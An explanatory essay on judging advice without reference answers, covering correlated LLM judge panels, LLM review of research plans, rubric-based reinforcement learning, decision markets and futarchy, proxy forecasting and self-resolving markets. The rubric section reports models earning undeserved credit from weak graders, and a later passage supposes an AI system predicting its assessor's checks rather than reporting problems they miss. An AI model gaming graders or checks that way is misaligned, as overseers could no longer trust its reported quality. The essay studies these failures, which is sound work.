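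In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine LLMs from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, with the majority view of 100 people as the reference answer. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy who all agreed would almost never be wrong. The same calculation for human annotators gave an effective number of judges between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets of items, which suggests that people's errors overlap less.

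Other panels show similar losses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten model judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when they are unanimous. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts, used to check product data for online shops, were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a different family helped more than adding another prompt. The panel still did better than each of its members, so a panel can be useful despite these losses.

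All three calculations needed reference answers to identify errors. The correlation matters most for research proposals and business strategies, but it is hardest to measure for them because they have no reference answers.

### Reviewers and the soundness of research plans

Scientific conferences dealt with inconsistent experts long before anyone used LLMs as judges. In the NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021, a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted.

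The same result can look much better when reported as overall agreement. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, and the other committee would reject half of those. They accept the same 12.5% of papers and reject the same 62.5%, so they agree on 75%. But two committees that each chose a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5%, mostly because they would both reject so many.

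*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reviewers' opinions to test whether LLMs can recognise a badly designed study before anyone runs it. An LLM extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments, without the results, from papers submitted to ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. The benchmark includes only papers whose reviewers broadly agreed on soundness, and leaves out those with middling scores. About 35,000 submissions yielded 1,099 proposals, of which reviewers had considered 641 sound and 458 unsound.

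Twelve LLMs, none newer than early 2026, approved an average of 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong, approvals of unsound proposals fell to 20%, but approvals of sound ones fell to 36%. GPT-5.4, which had been the most accurate model, rejected every proposal.

The stricter instructions changed how often the models approved proposals, but hardly improved their ability to tell sound proposals from unsound ones. The gap between the approval rates for sound and unsound proposals was 18 points with the ordinary instructions and 16 points with the stricter ones. With the ordinary instructions, an average model would approve about 588 sound and 339 unsound proposals. About 63% of the approved proposals would be sound, compared with 58% of all the proposals, so a laboratory would gain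 very little from using the model as a filter.

The models could spot glaring problems. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that their experiments no longer matched their hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model evidently paid attention to the content, but it missed less obvious weaknesses.

The conference reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results, which may have influenced their judgments of soundness. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone, one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound, so their tendency to approve unsound proposals does not depend on which experts supply the answers.

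The published percentages imply that the two groups of experts agreed on about 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80%, when chance alone would give about 56%. But of the 119 proposals that the conference reviewers had considered sound, the researchers who saw only the plan judged about 50 unsound. Agreement alone cannot show which group was right, since good results may have made the reviewers too generous, or the short extracts may have left out details that would have reassured the researchers.

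### Training models on rubrics

Companies also use expert opinion to train models. One method is to write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. An LLM grader checks which criteria an answer meets, and the model's reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. If the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last earns 0.7. A rubric is easier to inspect than a single overall score, but it gives the model specific criteria to exploit.

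Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models this way on medical and scientific questions. Every 25 training steps, they asked three stronger LLMs to check each criterion for which a model had just begun to earn credit. With a weak grader, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. A typical error was to give full credit to an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader improved at first, then lost a quarter of its gain.

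With a stronger grader, the share of undeserved credits fell to between 15% and 28% and did not grow during training. But the rubric itself still had problems. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. The judges without the rubric were also LLMs and may have their own biases.

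*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports a better result with criteria derived from subject-matter experts. The paper notes that training will raise the rubric's own score whether or not the answers improve, so it checks the gains in other ways. The gains held up in these checks, including when judges who never saw the rubric compared each answer with a reference answer.

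That check needed reference answers, which do not exist for a market-entry plan or a proposal for safety research. A company could instead ask experts who have never seen the rubric to compare answers from before and after training, without telling them which is which. They might notice that the new answers were padded or inaccurate, but they would be much less likely to notice a flaw that they and the rubric's writers had both learned to overlook.

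## A betting market asked to choose between two coins

Unlike the experts who rated research proposals, people who bet on an outcome lose money when they are wrong. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use betting markets to choose between policies, as he recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, published in June 2025, the blogger Dynomight described a choice between two coins that such a market should misprice, and users of a forecasting website tried it. They pushed the price of a contract that paid $1 if one coin landed heads to about 90 cents, although they all knew the chance of heads was only 59%. A known correction for this bias requires the organisation to sometimes take an option it expects to be worse.

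### How a conditional market works

In an ordinary prediction market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 30 cents, the bettors as a group put the chance of the event at about 30%. In a *conditional market*, the organiser refunds every bet unless someone takes a stated action. A *decision market* is a set of conditional markets, one for each option, whose prices determine which option the organisation chooses.

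The Austrian firm could open two markets on whether it will earn at least €5 million over the next three years. Bets in the first count only if the firm enters Poland, and bets in the second count only if it stays out. If contracts trade at 64 cents in the first market and 55 cents in the second, the firm enters Poland, refunds all bets in the second, and pays the winners in the first three years later.

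In *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, Hanson describes a version without refunds. Traders can buy one claim that pays $1 if the United States moves troops and a war follows, and another that pays $1 if it moves troops at all. If these trade at 6 cents and 20 cents, the implied chance of war after a troop movement is 6/20, or 30%. Traders can work out the chance of war without a troop movement the same way, and the government can compare the two.

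Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes two of the many uses Hanson has suggested for such markets. An aid agency could use one to estimate how much a water purification project would reduce deaths in a region and compare it with other projects. Investors could bet on what a company's share price would be if its chief executive left. Hanson calls the version for governments *futarchy*. Elected representatives would define and measure national welfare, and markets would determine which policies to adopt to raise it.

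A decision market, like a randomised trial, lets decision-makers judge AI advice they do not understand. Suppose three AI systems recommend Poland, Hungary and staying at home, each with a long and persuasive argument. The board only has to compare three prices. Anyone, including the vendors of the other two systems, who spots a serious mistake in the case for Hungary can profit by betting against it. The systems could also bet. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses the payments from a decision market to train several learning agents.

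### The two coins

In Dynomight's example, coin A is a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Bettors trade contracts on both coins, and the organiser then flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds all bets on the other. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, so its contracts ought to cost slightly more.

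Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting website Manifold, set up this market in the summer of 2025. He added a rule that the organiser would reveal the true nature of coin B 24 hours before trading closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the website's newsletter, reports that coin B soon rose to 90%, or 90 cents for a $1 contract. Another user opened more markets to correct the price, but the large gap between the coins remained.

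The bettors had a good reason to pay so much. Suppose someone pays M dollars for a coin B contract. If coin B always lands heads, other bettors will push up its price after the reveal, the organiser will flip it, and the contract will pay $1. If coin B always lands tails, its price should collapse. The organiser will then probably flip coin A and refund the M dollars. Let q be the chance of a refund if coin B is all tails. The bettor breaks even when

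M = 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × q × M,

which gives

M = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41q).

| Chance of a refund if coin B is all tails (q) | Break-even price of coin B |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.59 |
| 0.04 | $0.60 |
| 0.50 | $0.74 |
| 0.84 | $0.90 |
| 1 | $1.00 |

A coin A contract is worth 60 cents whatever the chance of a refund, because the organiser's decision to flip coin A gives no information about how it will land. Once q is above about 4%, a coin B contract is worth more than a coin A contract. The observed price of 90 cents implies that bettors put the chance of a refund at about 84%, if they made no other allowance for mistakes.

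Bettors might also have worried that the organiser would flip coin A even when coin B was all heads. Hanson's own analysis assumes that the wrong coin is flipped with the same probability, α, whether or not coin B is all heads. The break-even price is then 0.59(1 − α) / (0.59 − 0.18α), and a price of 90 cents implies that α is about 14%. If α were 50%, the choice of coin would not depend on how coin B lands, and the price would fall back to 59 cents.

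This was one small market, and Manifold's users bet with a virtual currency called mana, not real money, so some may have traded for fun or to make a point. But Dynomight had predicted the direction of the error, and the calculation above explains it. The result is good evidence that the bias can occur, but it does not show how large or common it would be in ordinary decisions.

The market also recovered before it could do any harm. Once the organiser revealed coin B's nature, the prices were right, so the rule would have picked the better coin, but the prices would have badly misled anyone who consulted the market a week earlier.

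The newsletter article objects that the example is artificial because everyone knew the exact odds and knew that the organiser would reveal coin B's nature before the market closed. Someone who thought coin B had "somewhere around a 60% chance" would have much the same reason to overpay, so the example does not depend on exact odds. It does depend on the expected reveal, which real organisations do not usually schedule, though they often learn more about their options between consulting forecasters and making a decision.

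Manifold's users also tried a decision market in a match of rock-paper-scissors. Their opponent, a user called Tumbles, chose each move in secret before the betting began. The users then played whichever move had the highest price, and contracts on that move paid out if they won the best-of-seven match. They won 4–3. This was a good result given that Tumbles knew the secret move and could place misleading bets early in each round, but a team that played at random would win such a match half the time.

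### What a price of 90 cents measured

The price of coin B was a good estimate of how often it lands heads when the organiser chooses to flip it, which is higher than its overall chance of heads. In 100 such markets, coin B would be all heads in 59 and all tails in 41. If q is 0.84, the organiser flips coin B in all 59 of the first group and in about 6.6 of the second, so it lands heads in 59 out of 65.6 flips, or 90%. Someone who flipped coin B regardless of the market would have a 59% chance of heads.

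Statisticians write the first number as P(heads | flip B), the probability of heads given that somebody flips coin B. They write the second as P(heads | do(flip B)), the probability of heads if somebody steps in and flips it regardless. The organisation needs the second number because it describes only the effect of flipping the coin, whereas the first also includes everything that bettors would learn from the decision to flip it.

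Dynomight illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Someone betting on a stranger's survival should therefore consider the stranger's vitamin D level, even if vitamin D does nothing. But the decision to take a supplement should be based on randomised trials, which suggest at most a small benefit.

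A board can create the same problem when it decides whether to dismiss a chief executive. Suppose a company's shares trade at $300 and a new chief executive would add $5. Bettors think the board may have discovered an accounting fraud that would eventually cost shareholders $100 a share, whoever runs the company. If they would put the chance of fraud at 20% after a dismissal and close to zero otherwise, they would expect a share price of $300 + $5 − 0.2 × $100 = $285 with a dismissal and about $300 without one. A board that followed the market would therefore keep the chief executive, even though a replacement would add $5 a share.

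Hanson's slides from 2002 already list "decision selection bias" as a potential problem. In *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), a blogger called Anders_H gives an example in which the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States is 2/7 whichever presidential candidate someone puts in office. But the chance given that voters elect one candidate differs from the chance given that they elect the other, because each would win in different circumstances.

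Hanson's usual answer is to let the market make the decision. If the board promises to follow the prices, a dismissal no longer reveals what the board knows. Dynomight designed the two-coin example to show that this is not always enough. The organiser in that example had no secret opinion about which coin to flip and followed the prices exactly.

### Dynomight's impossibility argument

Dynomight argues that no payment formula can correct the prices in one kind of market. In this market, a bettor pays x for a contract, and trading ends at a final price Y. If Y is below a threshold c, the organiser takes no action and refunds x. Otherwise, the organiser acts, which leads to an outcome Z, and pays the bettor using any formula based on x, Y and Z.

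Suppose Anna and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that the organiser will cancel a market on a coin. They also agree about everything that could happen if the market goes ahead, in which case they both expect a 70% chance of heads. They disagree only about the coin if the market is cancelled. Anna thinks that it would then have a 10% chance of landing heads, and Ben thinks 50%. Their overall estimates are

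- Anna: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 40%
- Ben: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 60%

Anna and Ben get the same refund if the market is cancelled, and they expect the same payments if it goes ahead. The only thing they disagree about never affects their payments, so no formula can make them bid different prices for the contract, such as 40 cents for Anna and 60 for Ben.

The argument requires the bettors to agree on the full joint distribution of the final price and the outcome when the market goes ahead. Dynomight originally required only that they expect the same average outcome, and added the stronger condition after a reader, Baram Sosis, pointed out the gap. Two bettors could expect the same average outcome but disagree about its spread, and some formulas would pay them differently.

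The argument is correct but narrower than the title of Dynomight's post suggests, because it concerns a single market with a fixed threshold, while a decision market compares several prices. Another reader objected that an organisation doesn't need every price to be honest as long as the best option has the highest one. Dynomight replied that the proof could probably be extended to a varying threshold, but the result would still concern whether prices are honest, not which option wins.

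### Hanson's reply

Hanson agrees that coin B's price was heavily biased. He blames the order of events, in which new information comes out after bettors set a price and someone then uses that information to make the decision. To avoid the bias, he thinks organisations should announce a decision just before they take it, so that bettors do not expect further news, and let people with inside information trade.

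Dynomight had also proposed a harder version in which the prices are still wrong when the decision is made. Each day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market, a 2 reveals which kind of coin B is, and any other number changes nothing. The market is equally likely to close before or after the reveal. If coin B has the higher price before the reveal, the organiser flips it whenever the market closes first, even though it is the worse coin. Someone who bets on coin B therefore has a 50% chance of a refund if it is all tails, which gives the break-even price of 74 cents in the table.

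This mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but a small change to the example makes the loss much larger. If the chance that coin B always lands heads is h, its break-even price under these rules is 2h / (1 + h). At h = 45%, that is 62 cents, still more than the 60 cents for coin A. The organiser could then flip coin B, with a 45% chance of heads, instead of coin A, with a 60% chance.

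Hanson's solution is to hold a new decision market each time the organiser might act, with three options: flip coin A now, flip coin B now, or wait. Bets on flipping coin B now would count only if the organiser flipped it before learning anything more, so they would trade at 59 cents. If the reveal were certain to come eventually and waiting had no drawbacks, waiting would give a 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 84% chance of heads, and the market would correctly favour it.

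This works for coins, but it would be cumbersome for a firm. If the board could enter Poland in any week over the next six months, it would need about 26 rounds of betting with three markets in each, and enough knowledgeable people to trade in all of them. Bettors would also have to predict how well the board would use the extra time.

A commenter on Dynomight's post offered a different defence, that conditional markets may misprice unlikely options but still put the best option first. Suppose doctors would amputate a patient's leg only if tests gave a particular result, which has a 1% chance of happening. A trader can safely bid up the contract on amputation, because they will almost certainly get a refund if it's a bad idea. But nobody should bid it into first place without good evidence that the operation would work, because the doctors might then perform it.

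That defence is reasonable when the decision depends only on what bettors already know. It failed in the coin market because bettors expected to learn coin B's true nature before anyone flipped it, so they could put it in first place without much risk. The commenter's defence and Hanson's therefore depend on nearly the same condition, that nothing important becomes known between the last trade and the decision.

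Dynomight and Hanson still disagree about what happens when bettors know different things. Dynomight points out that the final price reveals what other bettors know, so a bettor who expects them to be better informed should allow for that when bidding. Dynomight accepts that the last person to bid has a reason to be honest, but worries that everyone would wait until the last second. Hanson argues that bettors will settle on the most profitable estimate, and that this is also the right one to use for the decision. Neither gives a general proof about which option would win.

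Hanson also thinks that serious errors are rare. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he constructs a case in which a market would wrongly advise a company to keep its chief executive, then varies how the company's value under a new chief executive relates to its value under the current one. In most of the variations, the market does not give wrong advice. But the companies are hypothetical, so the results do not show how often real organisations face the bad cases. Hanson writes that theory has limits and that he hopes to run laboratory experiments.

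### Choosing at random some of the time

Decision markets also let experts lie without penalty about any option the organisation does not take. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that a proper scoring rule does not prevent this, because the forecasts help determine which single outcome anyone observes.

Suppose the firm's current forecasts give Poland a 60% chance of success and Hungary 50%. An expert knows the true chances are 65% and 20%. The firm will enter the country with the higher forecast, and it pays forecasters $1,000 times the amount by which they reduce the squared penalty (p − o)². On average, moving a forecast from r to the true probability q reduces that penalty by (r − q)².

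If the expert is honest about both countries, the firm enters Poland and the expert earns an average of $1,000 × 0.05² = $2.50. If the expert falsely reports a 10% chance for Poland, the firm enters Hungary. The expert then earns an average of $1,000 × 0.3² = $90 for correcting the forecast for Hungary, and the firm never finds out that the forecast for Poland was a lie. By lying, the expert earns $87.50 more on average, and the firm's chance of success falls from 65% to 20%.

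Chen, Kash and colleagues worked out how to fix this in 2011, and Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, restate the method. The organisation must give every option some chance of being the one it takes, and divide each forecaster's score by that chance. If the firm takes option j with probability φⱼ, and an honest forecaster expects to score sⱼ on it, the expected payment is

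Σ φⱼ × (sⱼ / φⱼ) = Σ sⱼ.

The probabilities cancel out, so forecasters expect to earn as much as they would if the firm could try every option and score every forecast. They therefore have no reason to influence which option the firm chooses.

Suppose the firm enters the country with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other country 5% of the time. An honest expert now expects to earn $2.50 + $90 = $92.50. The false forecast for Poland increases the average penalty by 0.55² − 0.05² = 0.30, which costs the expert $300. The $90 for Hungary reduces the liar's expected loss to $210.

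This is consistent with Dynomight's impossibility argument, which assumes that the organiser never acts when the price is below the threshold. Under the random rule, the organiser sometimes acts on a low-priced option, and Anna and Ben's disagreement would then affect their payments.

The expert's income becomes much less predictable, because the firm multiplies the score by 20 for an option it takes 5% of the time. An honest expert who lowers the forecast for Hungary from 50% to 20% will usually get nothing, because the firm will usually enter Poland. When the firm does enter Hungary, the expert receives $4,200 if the venture fails but owes $7,800 if it succeeds. The method gives an incentive to be honest only to people who care about average earnings and can afford such losses.

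Wang and Pfeiffer show that the firm can avoid collecting large debts from forecasters by selling contracts without refunds and raising the payment for winning. A contract on success in Hungary might cost 20 cents and pay $20 if the firm enters and succeeds there. If the chance of entry is 5% and the chance of success after entry is 20%, the contract is worth 0.05 × 0.20 × $20 = 20 cents. Bettors cannot lose more than they paid, but the organiser may have to make some very large payments.

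The organisation also has to take bad options sometimes. If entering the wrong country costs it €3 million more than entering the right one, a 5% chance of doing so costs an average of €150,000 per decision. Over 20 such decisions, there is a 64% chance that it will deliberately enter the wrong country at least once. This may be worth accepting to get honest forecasts when the losses are small and the organisation makes many similar decisions.

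This method is poorly suited to decisions where a bad option could do permanent damage. A company that used it to decide whether to release an AI model would sometimes have to release one that the market considered dangerous. Reducing the chance to one in a thousand would make this rarer, but the company would then have to multiply the scores by 1,000. If it promised never to release such a model, forecasters could again lie without penalty about what a release would do.

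Forecasters also have to believe the board's promise to follow the random choice. A board that draws the 5% option will be strongly tempted to draw again. Wang and Pfeiffer note that forecasters do not need to know the exact probabilities, but must trust that every option has a real chance. If they expect the board to cheat, they have the same reason to lie as before.

Hanson suggests that an organisation could limit the harm from randomising by randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have accepted, since failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He acknowledges that this would improve only the estimates of what happens without a proposal. One of his readers asked whether the bets would also have to depend on the rejection being random, and it seems they would. If the market favours half of all proposals, the organisation rejects 50%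 based on the market and another 2.5% at random. Only about one rejection in 21 is then random, so most bets on rejection would still be subject to the bias.

Some organisations may not need to randomise over every option. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) argues that this is unnecessary for small loans, where the lender later observes whether each borrower repays. A firm that consults only one expert can also offer that expert a share of its profit. The expert then earns most by recommending the option they believe is best, so the firm can follow the advice without randomising. This arrangement does not settle which advice to follow when several experts disagree.

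A market could also forecast the result of a randomised trial, which measures the effect of an action directly. The organisation would run only some of the trials and refund bets on the others. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes a small attempt in which people bet on the results of the author's self-experiments. The author completed two, one on vitamin D₃ and one on working in timed intervals. Evidence of 0.836 bits would raise someone's confidence in an idea from 50% to about 64%. However, the author calls the calculation "very bad statistical practice", and two experiments are too few to establish much.

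### Paying people to forecast a proxy

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose a way to get honest forecasts without deliberately taking bad options. The organisation pays forecasters to predict a *proxy*, which is some other information related to the outcome. It can score these forecasts whichever option it takes, so it is free to take the best one.

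Suppose a company is considering a new product and has run a small customer survey, which it keeps secret. The survey has a 2/3 chance of being favourable if the product will succeed and a 1/3 chance if it will fail. The company asks outside experts to forecast the survey result and pays them according to a proper scoring rule.

An expert who thinks the product has probability p of success should forecast a favourable survey with probability

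f = (2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p) = (1 + p)/3.

The company can reverse the formula to get p = 3f − 1. A forecast of 5/9, for example, means that the expert puts the chance of success at 2/3. If the expert's information is independent of the survey, the company can combine the two, raising its estimate to 80% if the survey was favourable or lowering it to 50% if it was unfavourable.

The company pays the expert immediately, even if it will take years to learn whether the product succeeded. But because the survey is a noisy proxy, experts have less reason to work carefully. An expert who discovers that the chance of success is 2/3 rather than 1/2 changes their forecast of the survey only from 1/2 to 5/9. Under the squared penalty, the average reward for this discovery is a ninth of what it would be for forecasting the outcome itself. The company can pay nine times as much, but the expert's earnings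 will then depend much more on luck.

The method also assumes that the company's information and the experts' information are independent once the true outcome is fixed. If the survey and the experts both relied on the same misleading market report, the experts would earn money by predicting the survey's mistake. Similarly, an AI system that knew its assessor's habits would earn more by predicting what the assessor's check would find than by reporting a problem the check would miss.

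Wang and Pfeiffer offer two variants for a company without a survey of its own. The company can give one expert a share of the profit in return for honest information, and ask the others to forecast what that expert will say. Or it can ask two experts for information and reward them for agreeing. A penalty based on earlier tasks then discourages them from always giving the same answer. In both variants, the experts who supply the proxy must not collude with those who forecast it.

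So far, the support for proxy forecasting comes from mathematics and computer simulations. In the simulations, Wang and Pfeiffer had learning programs forecast a proxy for two actions, with the same 2/3 and 1/3 probabilities as in the example above. The programs' decisions became about as good as those of a statistical model with access to all their information. The simulated information was independent by design, so the simulations did not test independence, the assumption most likely to fail in practice.

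### Organisations that use decision markets

Some organisations already use decision markets, mostly in the cryptocurrency industry. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is run by people who hold its digital tokens, usually through votes that software carries out. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) reports that DAOs are very interested in futarchy and mentions a project, Butter, that has built tools for it. It also warns that a few people may end up designing the markets, even if members approve them in a routine vote.

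There is little evidence so far on whether these markets lead to better decisions. Even with a long record of successful proposals, no one would know what the token's price would have been if those proposals had been rejected.

Most of the discussion concerns ways in which the markets could fail. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on a research forum for the cryptocurrency Ethereum, considers a DAO that accepts a proposal if its token trades at least 2% higher in the market for acceptance than in the market for rejection. Suppose someone asks for $600,000 to run an advertising campaign. There is a 20% chance that a major exchange will join in, which would make the campaign worth $1.2 million. Otherwise it is worth $100,000. On average, the proposal loses

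$600,000 − (0.2 × $1,200,000 + 0.8 × $100,000) = $280,000.

If bettors expect to learn before the market closes whether the exchange has joined, the proposal will mostly pass when the news is good. In that case it gains $600,000, or 2% of the token's value in this example, which is just enough to pass. This is the same bias as in the coin market, and it gives people a reason to make proposals before the important details are settled.

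However, the example works only if the DAO never accepts the campaign without the exchange. Otherwise, bettors would expect a gain of less than 2% and the proposal would miss the threshold. Without the 2% requirement, the bias would be harder to avoid, because the market would favour the campaign as long as the DAO accepted fewer than 30% of the bad versions.

People can also manipulate the prices. In another example, a consultant asks the DAO for $1 million for work the DAO does not need. To keep the proposal from failing, the consultant buys tokens in the acceptance market for 4 cents more than they are worth. If other traders sell the consultant 10 million tokens at this price, the consultant loses $400,000 on them but still makes $600,000. Traders would have to sell 25 million tokens to remove the profit. If the proposal fails, the consultant gets a refund on the tokens and loses almost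 nothing.

A user of Kleros, a DAO that settles disputes, replied that this may be more of a problem in theory than in practice. Someone had asked Kleros for a job at an inflated salary, which might have cost it 1% or 2% of its value. The user would have priced the token 5% to 10% lower if the proposal passed, because accepting it would suggest that Kleros would give in to similar requests later. If enough traders think this way, manipulation becomes much more expensive. But this is only how one trader says they would bet, and the person who wrote the post questioned why accepting one bad proposal should lead to others.

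A DAO can lose money even if every price is accurate. Suppose a trading firm asks for $500,000 for services worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw its existing support if the DAO refuses. The threat lowers the token's expected value after a rejection, so accepting the proposal is the better option once the threat is made. Market prices will favor paying, which may encourage the firm to make another threat next year.

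The post recommends settling some bets only after random decisions, to remove the selection bias, but random decisions would have the drawbacks described above. It also recommends having trusted reviewers reject vague or threatening proposals before betting begins. The reviewers would have to decide which proposals are abusive, so the DAO would again depend on the kind of expert judgement the market was supposed to replace.

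## Scoring forecasts whose outcome may never be seen

A decision market can score a forecast only for the option that someone takes. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed a *self-resolving market*, which needs no outcome. The organiser pays earlier forecasters by comparing their forecasts with the last one. They prove that forecasters earn the most by being honest, provided that everyone else is honest and several strong assumptions hold. Experiments on such methods are scarce, and the assumptions will probably fail if all the forecasters are copies of one AI model. Another approach is to test a system on past questions as if their answers were still unknown, but it is hard to stop the answers from leaking into the test.

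### How the market works

Suppose the Austrian firm has spent three years in Poland and wants to know whether it would have earned more by staying out. No event will settle this. The firm opens a market at a probability of 0.5 and invites people who each know something relevant, such as a buyer for an Austrian hotel chain or a rival's former accountant. They take turns giving one probability each, based on the earlier forecasts and what they know themselves.

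After each report, the organiser stops the market with a fixed probability. A 2% chance of stopping gives an average of 50 reports. The last few forecasters, say six, receive a flat fee. Nobody knows in advance who they will be, and anyone making a report has about an 11% chance of being one of them. The organiser pays everyone else according to how much they moved the forecast towards the final one. If the previous forecast was p, the forecaster reported q and the final forecast is r, the payment is

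r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose the hotel buyer moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7. If the market ends at 0.8, the buyer earns

0.8 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ +0.17.

If the market ends back at 0.5, the buyer loses money:

0.5 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.5 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ −0.09.

At $100 a point, the buyer gains $17 or loses $9. The buyer breaks even if the final forecast is about 0.60.

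This method uses a proper scoring rule but scores each forecast against the final forecast instead of the outcome. Forecasters therefore earn the most, on average, by reporting what they expect the final forecast to be. If later forecasters are honest and well informed, that should be the same as reporting what they believe. A buyer who believes 0.7 may think the market could end at 0.9 or at 0.4, but if they expected it to end above 0.7 on average, they should already have reported more than 0.7.

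The organiser's costs are limited because the payments add up to what one person would have earned by making all the scored moves at once. In a market that opens at 0.5, the organiser pays at most ln 2, or $69 at the same rate, plus the flat fees.

### Why the final forecaster must come much later

If the organiser compared each forecast with the next one, some forecasters could profit by lying. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market stands at 0.5 and one forecaster has evidence that lowers the probability slightly, to 0.49. Favourable evidence was unlikely, but it would have raised the probability to 0.99. The next forecaster knows almost nothing and will believe whatever the first one reports.

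An honest report of 0.49 earns almost nothing, because the forecast barely moves. A false report of 0.99 leads the next forecaster to report about 0.99 too, and earns 0.64. Both reports closely match the later forecast, but the payment is larger when the two forecasters agree on a probability close to certainty.

The remedy is to let more people report before the market settles, so that their information outweighs the lie. The number needed depends on how much they know. If everyone has a hint that is right 70% of the time, the paper's formula guarantees that honest reporting earns the most once six more people have reported. If later forecasters know as little as the second one in the example, the formula requires more than a million reports for the same guarantee.

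### What the proof assumes and what it establishes

The proof makes five assumptions. Forecasters are perfectly rational, care only about their average earnings, and know this about one another. They share a *common prior*, meaning they would all give the same probability if they had the same information. Different information leads to different forecasts, so later forecasters can work out what an earlier one knew. Everyone has at least a little information, and nobody's information is close to conclusive.

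The remaining assumption is that the forecasters' information is independent given the true answer. For example, if staying out would have been better, the hotel buyer must be equally likely to have seen a bad sign whatever the accountant saw. The assumption fails if both read the same misleading trade magazine.

Under these assumptions, honesty is an *equilibrium*. If all the others report honestly and expect honesty in return, no forecaster can expect to earn more by lying. The final forecast then combines everything the forecasters knew, but it may still be wrong. If everyone invited starts with the same overestimate of the Austrian market, they can all report honestly, earn their payments and mislead the firm. In an ordinary prediction market, they would lose money once the outcome was known.

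The final forecaster also has a lot of influence. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), which considers using self-resolving markets to settle which claims are relevant to an argument, calls this trader "extremely powerful". Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several late forecasts, which would reduce the influence of any one careless or dishonest person. *Carroll Mechanisms* also points out that people who disagree about fundamentals may not share a common prior.

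Honesty is not the only equilibrium. Suppose every forecaster expects the others to repeat 0.5 whatever they know. Anyone who reports something else will lose money when the market ends at 0.5, so everyone repeats 0.5 and the firm learns nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues cannot rule out this *uninformative equilibrium*, but their payment rule makes it unattractive because someone who repeats the previous forecast earns ln 1 = 0.

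The first forecaster is an exception. If the market opens at 0.5 and everyone has agreed to say 0.99, the first forecaster earns 0.64 and the others earn nothing. A group could arrange this and split the money, although it would have to include nearly everyone. If all the forecasters swapped "yes" and "no", they would also earn as much as if they had been honest.

A small design change meant to pay forecasters sooner can make things much worse. If the organiser compares each forecast with one made a fixed, even number of reports later, forecasters could alternate between 0 and 1. Each forecast would then completely reverse the previous one and match the one that determines its pay, so the formula would give every forecaster an infinite payment.

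### Paying people to predict one another

Several older methods also pay people by comparing their answers. The simplest rewards two people for giving the same answer. This works for labelling pictures, but it can discourage precise answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 methods, gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx. They will earn more by typing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because their partner probably won't know the species.

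*Peer prediction* tries to fix this by treating each answer as evidence about what others will say. A reviewer who likes a paper has reason to think other reviewers will like it too, so the organiser scores the reviewer's answer as a prediction of theirs. To set the payments, the organiser needs to know how strongly honest answers are correlated.

In 2014, Gao, Mao and colleagues tested a simple version of paying people for agreement. Participants soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, while people who received a flat payment were more truthful. According to Lehmann, the experiment made cheating unusually easy because participants played many rounds, and honesty took no effort. Still, it shows that paying for agreement can produce less truthful answers than paying a flat amount.

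In the *Bayesian truth serum*, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. The organiser doesn't need to know beforehand how one person's answer relates to another's, but the calculation is hard to explain, so most researchers have simply told participants that honest answers would earn the most.

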